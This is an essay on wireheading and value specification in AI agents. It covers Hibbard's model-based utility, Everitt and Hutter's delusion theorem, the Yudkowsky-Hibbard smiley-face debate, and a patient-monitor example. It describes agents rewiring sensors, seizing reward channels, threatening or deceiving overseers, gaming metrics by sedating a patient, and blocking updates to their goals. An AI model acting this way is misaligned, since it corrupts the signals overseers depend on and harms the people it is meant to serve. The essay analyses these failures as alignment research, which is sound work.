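An agent that keeps b true cannot see the results of the coin tosses. Its last observation of s becomes useless at the next toss, which comes within four steps, and every guess from then on has a 0.5 chance of being right. Its long-run utility is therefore 0.5, and it would do better to keep observing s.

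Hibbard's figure of 0.875 assumes that the agent already knows the current value of s when it predicts the next one. In his general framework, however, an agent acts before it receives the observation for the same step. It must therefore predict two steps beyond its latest observation, so it guesses blindly on two steps out of four and averages 0.75, which is still more than the 0.5 it would average without watching s.

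An agent that received a utility of 1 when its guess matched the next *observation* would use the delusion box, like Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent. It would set b to true and c to whatever it had just guessed, so its utility would be 1 at every step. The two goals give identical scores as long as b is false.

### Is there always a reason to keep watching?

Hibbard acknowledges that he has examples but no proof for a broad class of agents. He draws a general reason from the examples for why agents of this type will not delude themselves. To maximize utility, they need to sharpen the probabilities P(z | h, q), which requires them to keep observing the environment.

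The reason applies to Hibbard's two agents because both gain utility by guessing correctly. Most goals don't work this way, as the example of the dogs shows. With earplugs, Hibbard's utility was 0.68. Without them, he hears nothing with probability 0.8, and his utility is then 0.74. He hears a noise with probability 0.2, which lowers the chance that the dogs are resting to 0.4 and his utility to 0.44. The average is still 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.68. Sharper probabilities alone gain him nothing, because the higher utility when he hears nothing is offset by the lower utility when he hears a noise.

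Listening is useful once he can act on what he hears. Suppose he can go to the kitchen and fix any trouble, so that the dogs contribute 0.8 to his utility either way, but going lowers his utility by 0.1. If he hears a noise, he should go, for a utility of 0.7. If he hears nothing, he should stay, for 0.74. His average utility is now 0.732. With earplugs in, his best option is to go every time, for 0.7. An agent with a model-based utility function therefore has a reason to keep observing when the information could improve its later choices, which is often but not always the case.

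Hibbard points out one exception. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking again. Without the 1 percent flips, for example, the first agent could blind itself forever and still guess r correctly every time. The delusion box would still bring it no extra utility, so it would be indifferent to the box, and Hibbard's formula has no rule for choosing between equally good actions. In his 2014 book, he replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can ever predict it perfectly. This rules out the perfectly predictable world, but an agent in a random one may still be indifferent to events that it doesn't value or can't affect.

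Everitt and Hutter later gave a short formal version of the argument that doesn't rely on randomness. They split each state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and a delusion, meaning whatever the agent has done to its sensors. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, then

expected utility of action a = Σ B(inner state | a) · u(inner state)

where B is the probability that the agent assigns to each inner state. The delusion has dropped out of the formula, so the agent cannot gain by deluding itself. The result also tolerates small mistakes. If a delusion can change the utility of a state by at most ε, it can change the expected utility of an action by at most ε. Hibbard told them privately that his model-based functions were different in spirit from theirs, though they thought that a similar argument seemed to apply to both.

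The theorem guarantees only that the agent gains nothing by deluding itself, whereas the agents in Hibbard's examples lose by doing so. The theorem also assumes that the utility function refers to the inner state. In Hibbard's design, whether it does depends on the specification and the model.

### When the match or the model is wrong

A specification can visibly fail to match the model an agent learns. In the first example, the agent could have learned a model with no unobserved variable, or with several, which would have left it with nothing definite to maximize. Hibbard replies that a specification is an assumption about the environment, so his approach cannot work in every possible environment. But he expects people who build agents for the physical world to make valid assumptions and to write specifications flexible enough to match what the agents learn.

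A match with the wrong thing is more dangerous, because the agent keeps acting as if the match were correct. This could happen in the second example, where the specification refers to "the environment variable that is observed". The intended match is s, but if the procedure picked o, it would produce the agent that sets its own observations and scores 1 every time. Everitt and Hutter give the general form of this mistake, a utility function that takes the state of the world as its input but reads off the reward after the delusion has altered it. An agent with that function still prefers to delude itself, even though it has a model and calculates utility from states.

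They also doubt that designers could find the right part of a learned model. A utility function must work with the agent's own representation of the world, and if that is a neural network, the designers may be unable to tell what any part of it represents. Vague goals, such as making humans happy, are even harder to specify. A reinforcement learner avoids both difficulties because its designers only have to give it reward. The problem hardly arises in Hibbard's toy worlds, where each model has only a few variables and a one-line description is enough to identify the right one.

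Even a correct specification depends on the accuracy of the model it refers to. Hibbard replies, in a short 2013 note and again in his book, that agents with inaccurate models will suffer much simpler failures than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. His reply holds for errors that harm the agent by its own standards, which a designer is likely to notice. But other errors will make tampering look like success, and these are as dangerous in Hibbard's utility function as in Dewey's.

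Suppose that in the second example the agent had never switched b off again after turning it on during training. Its history would then fit a false model, in which c changes s itself, as well as it fits the true one, in which c replaces what the agent sees. An agent with the false model would expect to earn 1 at every step by making s match its guesses. It would keep b on and so would never see the old value of s reappear when b is switched off, which is the evidence that could correct it. Hibbard's agent avoids this error because it tries b both on and off during training. A powerful agent in the physical world would have far more ways to affect its own sensors, and nobody could be sure that it had tested them all before step M.

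Learning more about the world can also undo a good match. A few months before Hibbard submitted his article, Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) described what happens when an agent replaces the model in which its goal is defined. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, its utility function no longer has a definite meaning.

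De Blanc's remedy is to translate states of the new model into states of the old one and apply the old utility function to the result. He chooses the translation that makes the two models' behavior match as closely as possible. In his test case, an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor discovers that the corridor has five locations instead of four. The best translation his program found maps each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one and splits the new middle location about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent therefore still heads for the right-hand end. If its goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the new middle location would have received about half of the full utility, although the original goal didn't specify this. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it takes too much computation for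 large models.

Hibbard's design has some protection here, because the agent keeps the original specification and can match it again whenever its model changes. The description "the right-hand end of the corridor" fits a model with five locations as well as one with four. But a description in terms of atoms may match nothing in the quantum model, or something its author would not have recognized. Hibbard notes that the match may change as the agent learns, and compares this to the way people connect their motives to things such as their mothers in a model they keep revising. He offers no test of whether the new match is still what the designer intended.

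He ends his article by warning that no one can guarantee how an agent will behave, partly because an agent must run on physical hardware and our knowledge of physics is not settled. He also proves, under certain assumptions, that an agent will not choose to modify its own utility function. By 2014 he saw a problem with this. A utility function calculated from an early model only approximates what the designer wanted, and it improves only if the agent keeps updating it. But an agent that maximizes its present utility function may have a reason to stop the updates.

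## Why did Yudkowsky say that no simple signal could carry human values?

Yudkowsky argued that people value many different things and that a future lacking just one of them could be worthless. He expected a powerful machine with a simple measure of success to satisfy that measure and neglect everything else people value. The argument applies both to rewards and to the specifications that Hibbard's model-based agent depends on. Although a designer can specify John Smith's health in a few lines, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do the same for everything people care about. He developed much of this argument in a dispute with Hibbard that began years before model-based utility.

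### Tiny smiling faces

In a 2001 article, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard proposed giving machines love for all humans instead of laws to obey. "Relatively simple machines" would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, so that human happiness reinforced their behavior and unhappiness discouraged it.

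In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on an internet mailing list that a drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" could satisfy such a machine (quoted in Hibbard, 2003, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*). The machine would appear to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins.

Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces in a book chapter that he circulated as a draft in June 2006. He began with a story about a US Army neural network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs but learned to detect cloudy days instead. He then asked whether a machine hard-wired with a smile recognizer would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, points out that Yudkowsky went on to answer yes, so the question was not rhetorical.

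The two men exchanged five emails about the chapter between 5 and 15 June, under the subject line *Re: Two draft papers*. In his first email, Hibbard said that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than human perception, and that molecular smiley faces would certainly not fool it. He also said he had changed his design in 2004 so that one set of learning processes would keep relearning how to recognize people and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement, while another learned how to make people happy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one.

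This charge fails against the 2001 proposal, in which the recognizer and the powerful machine are separate programs. Simple machines train the recognizer first, and the powerful machine inherits it. That machine could know that a smiley face is not a person and still receive reinforcement for making one, because the recognizer determines what gets reinforced. Yudkowsky's first reply was that an AI does not look over its program and hand it back if the program does the wrong thing: "The AI *is* the code." He also explained why training would not catch the mistake. A young AI can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody can mark them as wrong, and by the time it can make them, they would outweigh any number of human frowns.

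Yudkowsky described the dispute again in his essay *Magical Categories*. In the discussion below it, he argued that Hibbard's answer makes the proposal worse. If a superintelligence can tell smiles from happiness, he said, it will keep pursuing smiles, because it is reinforced for them.

### What examples leave open

In his second email, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he meant that reinforcement learning would fail at intelligence or at friendliness, meaning safety for people. Yudkowsky answered that he meant friendliness, and he made his case most clearly in his email of 12 June.

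Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and putting them in the right category. Any competent system can tell a smile from a smiley face, since the images differ, but neither image contains a label that settles whether the two belong in the same category. He imagined training an AI on 15 labeled items, with three human smiles marked "plus" and 12 other things marked "minus". The AI then becomes a superintelligence and meets 18 new items, including kinds it has never seen. Two rules fit its training data equally well.

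| Items | Label in training | Rule 1: human smiles | Rule 2: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smiles | Plus | Plus | Plus |
| Dogs, cats, boats and a car | Minus | Minus | Minus |
| Galaxies and nanofactories | None | Minus | Minus |
| Smiley faces | None | Minus | Plus |

The rules disagree only about the three smiley faces among the new items. But if any rule is allowed, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to label the 18 new items, all consistent with the first 15 labels. The learner's bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others, therefore determines which rule it picks. More computing power doesn't help, because a larger network with the same bias would pick the same rule. Yudkowsky added that a trainer who wanted to detect the weather could have used the same photographs and labels as the army, and would then have considered it a mistake if the network detected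 tanks.

Hibbard replied in his email of 15 June that people agree about categories all the time, and almost unanimously about what a human is. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn that consensus if it were reinforced for agreeing with people about categories. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", which was a better wording than his own demand for accurate recognition.

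Yudkowsky was right that a finite set of examples does not determine a category, and that intelligence alone does not supply the missing information. He had not shown that a real machine would choose the smiley-face rule, and in the email he claimed only that there was a danger of it. Hibbard's point about consensus shows that the right bias is possible, since people learn the same categories from limited examples. But it leaves the machine depending on signs of agreement, and Yudkowsky had already described how a machine reinforced by agreement could manufacture tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

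The speakers are closer to reward seizure than the smiley faces are, because a machine that makes speakers has displaced the people whose judgment was supposed to correct it. A machine that makes smiley faces exploits a flaw in what its recognizer classifies as happiness, without tampering with the recognizer itself. The robot in Ring and Orseau's example similarly exploited a badly chosen reward by driving in circles.

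By then Hibbard had abandoned hard-wired recognition. He wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 article, though he saw no chance of that. He challenged Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design and listed six conditions for it. For example, the machine would assign people who had died the greatest possible unhappiness, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. It would combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to change the size of the population, such as averaging, and would weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The list is better evidence for his view than that dismissal, because Hibbard had started with "happiness" and needed several conditions to rule out ways of achieving it that he would have hated.

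### The argument of 2011

Yudkowsky's AGI-11 paper extends the case from smiles to simple goals in general. According to the abstract of *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), people who first hear of the problem of making a superintelligence safe tend to propose a simple design that supposedly solves it, or to deny that there is a problem. Yudkowsky's case against the simple designs, there and in his essays, rests on three premises:

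1. People value many things, and these do not reduce to one another or to a single quantity.
2. Leaving out even one of them can ruin the outcome.
3. A powerful optimizer with a simple criterion will find extreme cases that satisfy the criterion and lack everything it doesn't mention.

Together they imply that a superintelligence with a simple goal would probably produce a future of little value, even if the goal were something people really want. Yudkowsky concluded that the problem has a solution, but not a simple one, and that machines should learn and inherit human values in detail before refining them. His own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have a machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

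The first premise is that human values are complex. Yudkowsky's paper cites *Ethics*, a textbook in which the philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Complexity of value* claims that nobody could encode Frankena's list in a page of computer code. The usual measure of this complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. In an earlier essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky reasoned that a person's judgments have finite complexity because a brain is finite, but that describing them can still take a large number of bits.

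The essay's main example is a device that brings about whatever outcome its user asks for. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be farther from its center. The device can satisfy the request by throwing her out. If the user adds that she must live, she may still come out horribly burned, so the user has to mention her health as well. Each correction adds something the user already cared about but had not thought to mention.

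Complexity alone does not rule out conveying values through reward. A trainer who presses or doesn't press a button at each step can send one bit per step, so a million steps can carry up to a million bits. But as in the example of the 15 labels, all those bits concern situations that arose in training, and the machine has to extrapolate from them on its own to galaxies and nanofactories.

The Arbital article contrasts values with truth-finding, which it takes to have a simple core. A system that learns to find the truth on many problems will acquire that core and can then apply it to problems unlike any it has seen. If value has no such core, training a machine to do good on problems A, B and C does not assure that it will do good on problem D.

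The second premise, the fragility of value, is a separate and stronger claim, since a goal could have a thousand parts and lose very little when one went missing. Yudkowsky's main example of an essential part is boredom. People don't want to repeat even an excellent experience forever. A machine that had every human value except boredom might find the best experience and replay it endlessly. Another wiki entry on the complexity of value describes the likely result of such omissions as "a dull, boring loss" rather than anything deliberately evil.

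Smiley faces illustrate the third premise. The smiles people ordinarily see go with happiness fairly reliably, but of all the smiles a superintelligence could build, the one that takes the fewest atoms has no person attached. A more powerful machine searches a larger set of possibilities, so its best result is less likely to resemble the examples its designers had in mind.

Two of the nine references in Yudkowsky's paper are to Hibbard and none is to Dewey, Hutter, or Ring and Orseau, so the paper came to the subject through the old quarrel over happiness rather than through AIXI's reward channel. In 2006, though, Yudkowsky had told Hibbard that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but that introducing it would have taken too much space. Choosing what to reward and protecting the reward channel are still independent problems. If no agent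 could ever tamper with the channel, a reward for smiles would still produce smiley faces. A perfect measure of human values, delivered as a reward, would still give the agent a reason to seize the channel. Yudkowsky's recommendation to learn values in detail is close to what Dewey proposed in the same conference volume, but Yudkowsky offered no formula for it.

### Are human values really that complicated?

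The Arbital article concedes that nobody can establish the thesis without first settling what makes a value correct. The evidence for now is that Frankena's list is long and most of its items seem to have no short definition.

A hedonist would say that the list does have a core, because people want knowledge and friendship only for the pleasure they bring. Others look for the core in evolution. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared human values to the scoring function of Deep Blue, the chess computer, which had about 8,000 parts. The reader argued that anyone who knows the aim is to win at chess could discard all the parts and build something that works as well, and that human values are likewise implementation details of a simpler target. Another reader replied that the comparison would work only if Deep Blue did not care about the parts themselves. People do care about their values, and few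 would give up love and music on learning that something else spreads genes more efficiently. This reply seems sound, and I find no answer to it in the exchange.

A critic of the 2011 paper argued that designers may not need to build in boredom either, because any capable agent will behave as if it gets bored. An agent that keeps repeating itself gets stuck and fails at its goals, and science, engineering and space travel all require exploration. Yudkowsky thought most such agents would explore only as much as is efficient, then spend most of their time exploiting the best option they had found. The critic answered that exploring a galaxy would take a very long time. That may be true, but it only postpones the repetition, and exploring galaxies to make more paperclips doesn't by itself preserve what people like about novelty.

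Given these objections, the claim that human values are fragile is less well supported than the claim that they are complex. The boredom example makes it plausible that leaving out some values would be disastrous, but Yudkowsky gives no general way to tell which ones.

### What an obedient genie would do

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, test well-known moral theories as goals for a superintelligence. They assume the superintelligence has a utility function over states of the world, an architecture for which they cite Dewey and Hibbard in a footnote. They set reward maximizers aside because of wireheading and because such an agent doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. The remaining difficulty is what the utility function should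 contain.

They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will return in fifty years and enforce throughout the universe whatever moral principles people give it. It has unlimited power and takes every instruction literally. If told to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience. If told to minimize human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground, because that would be easier than satisfying their current desires, which are often inconsistent and conflict with other people's. Rules work no better, because two rules can conflict and no set of rules covers every situation.

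A more precise neuroscientific account of pleasure doesn't fix the pleasure theory. According to research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, sensations become pleasurable only when certain brain regions add a "pleasure gloss" to them. A machine built to maximize pleasure could apply the maximum gloss to every sensation, or to a single one that is easy to produce. If its designers defined pleasure more broadly, as any reward signal in a brain or a computer, it could build trillions of tiny minds and have each raise its own signal to the highest possible number. The machine would have no reward channel of its own to seize and no incentive to deceive itself about the world, but it would still fill the world with wireheaded minds. Dewey's and Hibbard's proposals address wireheading only in the agent itself, so they wouldn't prevent this.

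Muehlhauser and Helm call their examples "intuition pumps", and the examples are only as strong as the intuitions behind them. A convinced hedonist could accept the universe of tiny happy minds, but most people would not, which is some evidence that they value more than pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories based on the preferences people would have under ideal conditions.

### Do language models weaken the argument?

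By 2023, chatbots could discuss moral problems sensibly, which revived the question of what Yudkowsky had claimed. People who call human values difficult for a machine may mean any of three things: that no programmer could write the values down, that a machine could not learn them from evidence, or that it is hard to make a machine pursue them even if it has learned exactly what they are. Hibbard had treated the smiley faces as a failure to learn, whereas Yudkowsky had been talking about what the machine would pursue.

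Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. But he says they also claimed it would be hard to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person does. Barnett thinks that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, came close to being such a function, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. He sees this as more than understanding human values, since a machine that understands them might still lie about them or stay silent, while GPT-4 gives judgments that others can use.

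As evidence of the earlier view, Barnett quotes a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. His first explanation was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like this. He thinks the complexity of value shows that machines need to learn human values instead of having programmers write them out, but is little evidence about whether making AI safe is hard.

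Yudkowsky answered in the comments that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said that getting something into a machine's predictions is straightforward in theory, but getting it into the machine's preferences is hard. He said the complexity of human values matters because it makes the second task harder and more dangerous than if the designer had to convey only one bit. Barnett replied that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

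A commenter then restated Barnett's case in terms of program length, and Barnett accepted the summary. Writing out human values from scratch may take an enormous number of bits, but a program that contains a language model can instead include a short instruction to ask the model what is good. In symbols, the Kolmogorov complexity K(U) of a utility function U can be huge while K(U | q), its complexity given a model q, is small.

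Hibbard's short specifications rely on a learned model in the same way. Language models improve on his design in one respect, because a designer can question the model before writing the specification. MIRI's Rob Bensinger admits in Barnett's footnotes that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such good language ability so early. Barnett guesses that they expected it only just before human-level AI, too late to help.

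One skeptic replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good is also short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Defenders of Barnett's view called the comparison unfair because a person on the phone would be slower than the machine and lack the context for its decisions, while a language model could be part of the machine's own thinking. This answers the objection about speed, but it doesn't show that the machine would act on the model's answers, or that those answers would stay good once a powerful optimizer searched for outcomes the model rates highly. K(U | q) measures only how short a description of U can be given q, and the machine may end up with a different goal whose description is just as short.

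Yudkowsky also doubted that everyday morality was the right thing to extract. He wrote that a sane designer would want a superintelligence to value things that play no part in ordinary human life, such as corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) and having little impact on the world. Another commenter pointed out that people do write about these ideas, so the training data includes them too.

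Some participants questioned whether anyone could tell if a model cares about human preferences or only predicts them. One asked what evidence about the model's inner workings shows that GPT-4 merely predicts these preferences and has none of them itself. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might be faking its apparently ethical nature, but he finds it more plausible that its good behavior generalizes in the natural way. He acknowledges that this would not by itself make smarter machines easy to align.

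In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that machines would struggle to understand or predict human values. He said the essay was about the complexity of those values, which affects what a designer has to get a superintelligence to want.

Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the 2023 discussion, thought that language models already cared about people's preferences, and that the open problem was to make powerful systems care robustly. Such a system would have to care about nothing else that conflicted with those preferences, generalize correctly to new situations, and keep behaving well under much stronger optimization. GPT-4's answers to moral questions are evidence that a machine can learn the human categories that Hibbard had in mind in 2006. They are weak evidence about behavior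 under stronger optimization, because a chatbot that answers one question at a time is not searching through everything it could build for the easiest way to score well.

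## Is model-based utility really different from observation utility?

Hibbard's model-based utility function is an observation-utility function by Dewey's definition, because it assigns an expected utility to an interaction history. A designer would still build the two differently, since Hibbard specifies how the agent should get from its history to a judgment about the world, while Dewey requires a good judgment but leaves the method open.

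### One definition inside the other

Hibbard's agent scores a history h by choosing the most probable model and averaging utility over that model's hidden state histories:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z), where q = λ(h)

The formula's result depends only on the history h. Although the formula includes a model q and hidden states z, h alone determines q, and the sum covers every possible z. Two agents with the same program and the same history would therefore compute the same utility, even if one were in a hospital and the other in a perfect simulation of one.

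The definitions also differ in form, since Hibbard's agent collects utility at every step while Dewey's U scores a complete history H once. Adding up the steps removes this difference:

U(H) = Σₜ wₜ · u(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the part of H up to step t, and wₜ is the weight the agent gives that step. An observation-utility maximizer with this U ranks actions the same way Hibbard's agent does if both make the same predictions about the world and about their own later choices.

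Dewey's requirements also make observation utility resemble model-based utility. A properly designed U must be able to check the agent's sensors and infer distant events, so it has to contain something that works as a model of the world. Hay's term P(e | H) has the same role as Hibbard's P(z | h, q), since each is the probability of some fact about the world, given the history.

Anja Heinisch already treated the two designs as closely related in *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012). Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the institute that became MIRI, replaced AIXI's reward with a utility function over whole histories and described the agent in Hibbard's article as similar to her own. She cited Dewey for the trouble with rewards and gave an example in which AIXI gets a reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button, so it might threaten Bob, deceive him or get someone else to replace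 him. She calls a utility function strictly harder to supply than a reward, because the designer has to know it in advance, but also strictly safer. It is safer only if the designer chooses it well, since, as she points out, reward is one of the functions her formula allows.

One reader replied to Heinisch that a machine with nothing but sensory data has to tell real utility from apparent utility. Another writer tried to get around this in December 2012 by changing what the utility function takes as its input. AIXI considers every program that fits its history, so the writer proposed scoring each program by everything that happens in the world it describes, including events the agent never sees. The writer thought that a function of histories could not solve the problem, because it takes account only of what the agent can see. But the agent can average the scores of the programs that fit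 a complete history:

U(H) = Σ_q P(q | H) · U(q, actions in H)

An agent that maximizes this average makes the same choices, and the average is again a function of the history. The conversion loses nothing, because an agent must base its choices on its history anyway.

### How Hibbard read Dewey

Hibbard offered model-based utility as a solution to problems Dewey had raised. In places, however, his article extends Dewey's charge against reward maximizers to human-designed utility functions in general. Dewey's objection to hand-written utility functions was instead that nobody knows how to write a complete one. An agent with a badly written U might do great harm in pursuing what U describes, but it would have no reward signal to seize.

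Hibbard's claim on the mailing list, that any observation-utility maximizer can become a reward maximizer, may explain the wider reading, because someone who believed it would naturally look for a remedy outside Dewey's framework. The claim holds for utility functions that depend only on observations, as Ring and Orseau showed with the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents. It doesn't hold for Dewey's U, which also depends on the agent's actions and has to account for how reliable the agent's sensors are.

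Everitt and Hutter credit Hibbard with the idea of a utility agent, one that optimizes the state of the world instead of the evidence it receives. They cite Dewey only for value learning, call his proposal and some others "speculative or vague", and do not discuss the observation-utility maximizer. In their comparison, a utility agent avoids wireheading but is hard to control. They say that whether a value-learning agent avoids wireheading and how hard it is to control both depend on the details.

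### One patient and a monitor

The designs are easier to compare on a single decision. Suppose a machine caring for a patient has time for only one action. It can treat the patient, which works 80 percent of the time, or rewire the patient's monitor so that the monitor always reads "well." Without treatment, 10 percent of patients recover. The monitor is accurate unless the machine rewires it, and the reward is 1 when the monitor reads "well" and 0 when it reads "ill."

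| What the history contains | Probability, given the action | Reward | Utility defined on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine treats, monitor reads "well" | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Machine treats, monitor reads "ill" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine rewires, monitor reads "well" | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 |

A reward maximizer expects a reward of 0.8 from treating the patient and 1.0 from rewiring the monitor, so it rewires the monitor. An agent with a utility function defined on the patient expects a utility of 0.8 from treating the patient but only 0.1 from rewiring the monitor, so it treats the patient.

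The last column is the same for Dewey's observation-utility maximizer and Hibbard's agent, but they arrive at the 0.1 differently. Dewey's designer has to supply a U that detects the rewiring in the record of the machine's actions and then does not count the reading. Hibbard's designer supplies a description of the patient's health, and the machine learns from its own experience how monitors work and how often untreated patients recover.

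A value learner's choice depends on the weights in its pool. Suppose the pool contains only two functions, one that values a monitor reading "well" and one that values a patient who is well. Let p be the weight on the monitor function. Then

value of treating = 0.8

value of rewiring = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9p

The agent therefore rewires the monitor only if p is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. Dewey's rule uses the weights at the end of each history, so p is the weight after the rewiring. The score for treating is 0.8 whatever the weights are, because the two functions agree as long as the monitor is accurate.

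This agreement also means that the agent can never learn from accurate readings which function is right. Everitt and Hutter point out more generally that a utility function that values the observed reward is consistent with any reward the agent sees, whether or not its sensors are intact. They suggest that such functions might start with too little weight to ever give the agent enough reason to wirehead. In the example, any weight below 7/9 is small enough, unless the agent can raise p by its own actions. They try to remove that danger elsewhere in their paper.

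Suppose the machine has a third option, which is to sedate the patient permanently while keeping heart rate, blood pressure and breathing normal. If the designer has defined "well" by vital signs, sedation scores 1.0, against 0.8 for treatment. Both utility-based agents sedate the patient. The reward maximizer is indifferent between sedation and rewiring, since each gives it a reward of 1. The value learner also sedates the patient if no function in its pool requires the patient to be awake. If one does and has weight w, sedation scores 1 − w, so the agent still chooses it when w is below 0.2.

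In this case, the machine's model is accurate, the monitor works, and no one has deceived the machine. The designer left out something that people value, as Yudkowsky expected designers to do, and neither a better model nor a better check on the sensors would correct that omission.

### Differences in how the agent learns

A real difference is that Hibbard's agent relies on the single most probable model, while Dewey's formula lets U average over everything that might have happened. Suppose two models fit the machine's history. In one, the new wiring cures patients, and in the other it only changes the display. If the cure model has a probability of 0.6, Hibbard's agent uses that model alone and expects 1.0 from rewiring, so it rewires. An agent that averages the two models expects 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.1 = 0.64 from rewiring, so it treats the patient instead.

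Averaging is not always the more cautious method. If treatment worked only 40 percent of the time and the cure model had a probability of 0.4, the averaging agent would expect 0.46 from rewiring, so it would rewire. Hibbard's agent would adopt the display model and treat the patient.

The averaging agent has a reason to find out which model is right. Suppose, with the original numbers, that a free test could show this. The agent would then rewire if the cure model were true and treat the patient otherwise, which raises its expected utility from 0.8 to 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.92. An agent that plans as if its best model were certainly true assigns the test no value. This makes Hibbard's training phase more important, because the machine needs some other reason to test its models before it starts pursuing its final goal.

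But the difference between one model and many is smaller than it seems, because Hibbard's programs can contain chance events. A single program could begin by tossing a coin to decide whether the wiring cures patients. According to Everitt and Hutter, Hibbard also argued that his agents would avoid wireheading if the world model were a mixture of several models.

A designer could also write the training phase into Dewey's U by making it reward exploration before step M and good results afterwards. Dewey's own agents have no such phase.

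The largest practical difference is in how the utility function is specified. If Hibbard's machine discovers a new way to corrupt a monitor, its model will include that discovery, and so will its utility calculations, without any help from the designer. A U written out in full can't do this unless the designer foresaw the trick. A designer could put the same learning algorithm inside Dewey's U, but that would turn it into Hibbard's design.

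In an essay on wireheading, Brian Tomasik (2014) describes the step from sensing to modeling as a matter of degree. He treats an animal's liking for sweetness as a very simple model of the world, which a convincing artificial sweetener can fool. A richer model includes the facts that sweeteners exist, that the packet is labeled "artificial" and that labels are usually accurate. Tomasik thought his proposal resembled one of Hibbard's, though he hadn't read Hibbard's paper in detail.

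He expected agents with goals about the world to generally avoid wireheading, because they would judge a change to themselves by their present beliefs and values. He called the argument speculative and said he had heard of actual AI systems that wireheaded. He also thought that specifying such goals precisely would remain extremely difficult, since even distinguishing human beings from inanimate matter requires many common-sense principles.

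### Theorem 22 and Hibbard's objection

Theorem 22 in Everitt and Hutter's paper is the formal argument that an agent gains nothing by deluding itself if its utility depends only on the inner state of the world. In the patient example, the inner state is the patient's health. After rewiring, the monitor is rewired and the patient is either well (probability 0.1) or ill (probability 0.9). A utility function that ignores the wiring assigns these states 1 and 0, so the expected utility of rewiring is 0.1, the same as doing nothing.

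Their version for approximate functions shows how much error the design can tolerate here. If the wiring can change a state's utility by at most ε, rewiring scores at most 0.1 + ε, so it beats treatment only if ε is above 0.7.

Example 23 is their counterexample, the utility function that reads off the altered reward:

u(s) = d_s(u′(s))

Here u′(s) is the original reward in state s, and d_s is the change the tampered sensors make to it. In the patient example, u′(s) would be an accurate reading and d_s would turn every reading into "well." The function gives the rewired monitor a score of 1 even if the agent knows the patient is ill.

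Hibbard objected that his functions were different in spirit. Everitt and Hutter don't give his reasons and reply only that a similar argument seems to apply. The definitions do differ. Everitt and Hutter's function takes a state, which they assume divides cleanly into an inner state and a delusion, while Hibbard's takes a history and never makes that division.

Their reply nevertheless looks right under two conditions. Suppose that Hibbard's function values only the hidden state z, such as the patient's health, and that the agent uses the same model to predict the future and to score it. Then averaging over the possible future histories h′ gives

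Σ_h′ P(h′ | a) · Σ_z P(z | h′) · u(z) = Σ_z P(z | a) · u(z)

The observations drop out of the calculation, just as the delusion does in the theorem. An action's expected utility depends only on how likely the action is to leave the patient well. The second condition matters because an agent might instead score each future with the model it would have learned by then. The two sides need not be equal then, so the agent could gain by arranging to learn a model that gives higher scores.

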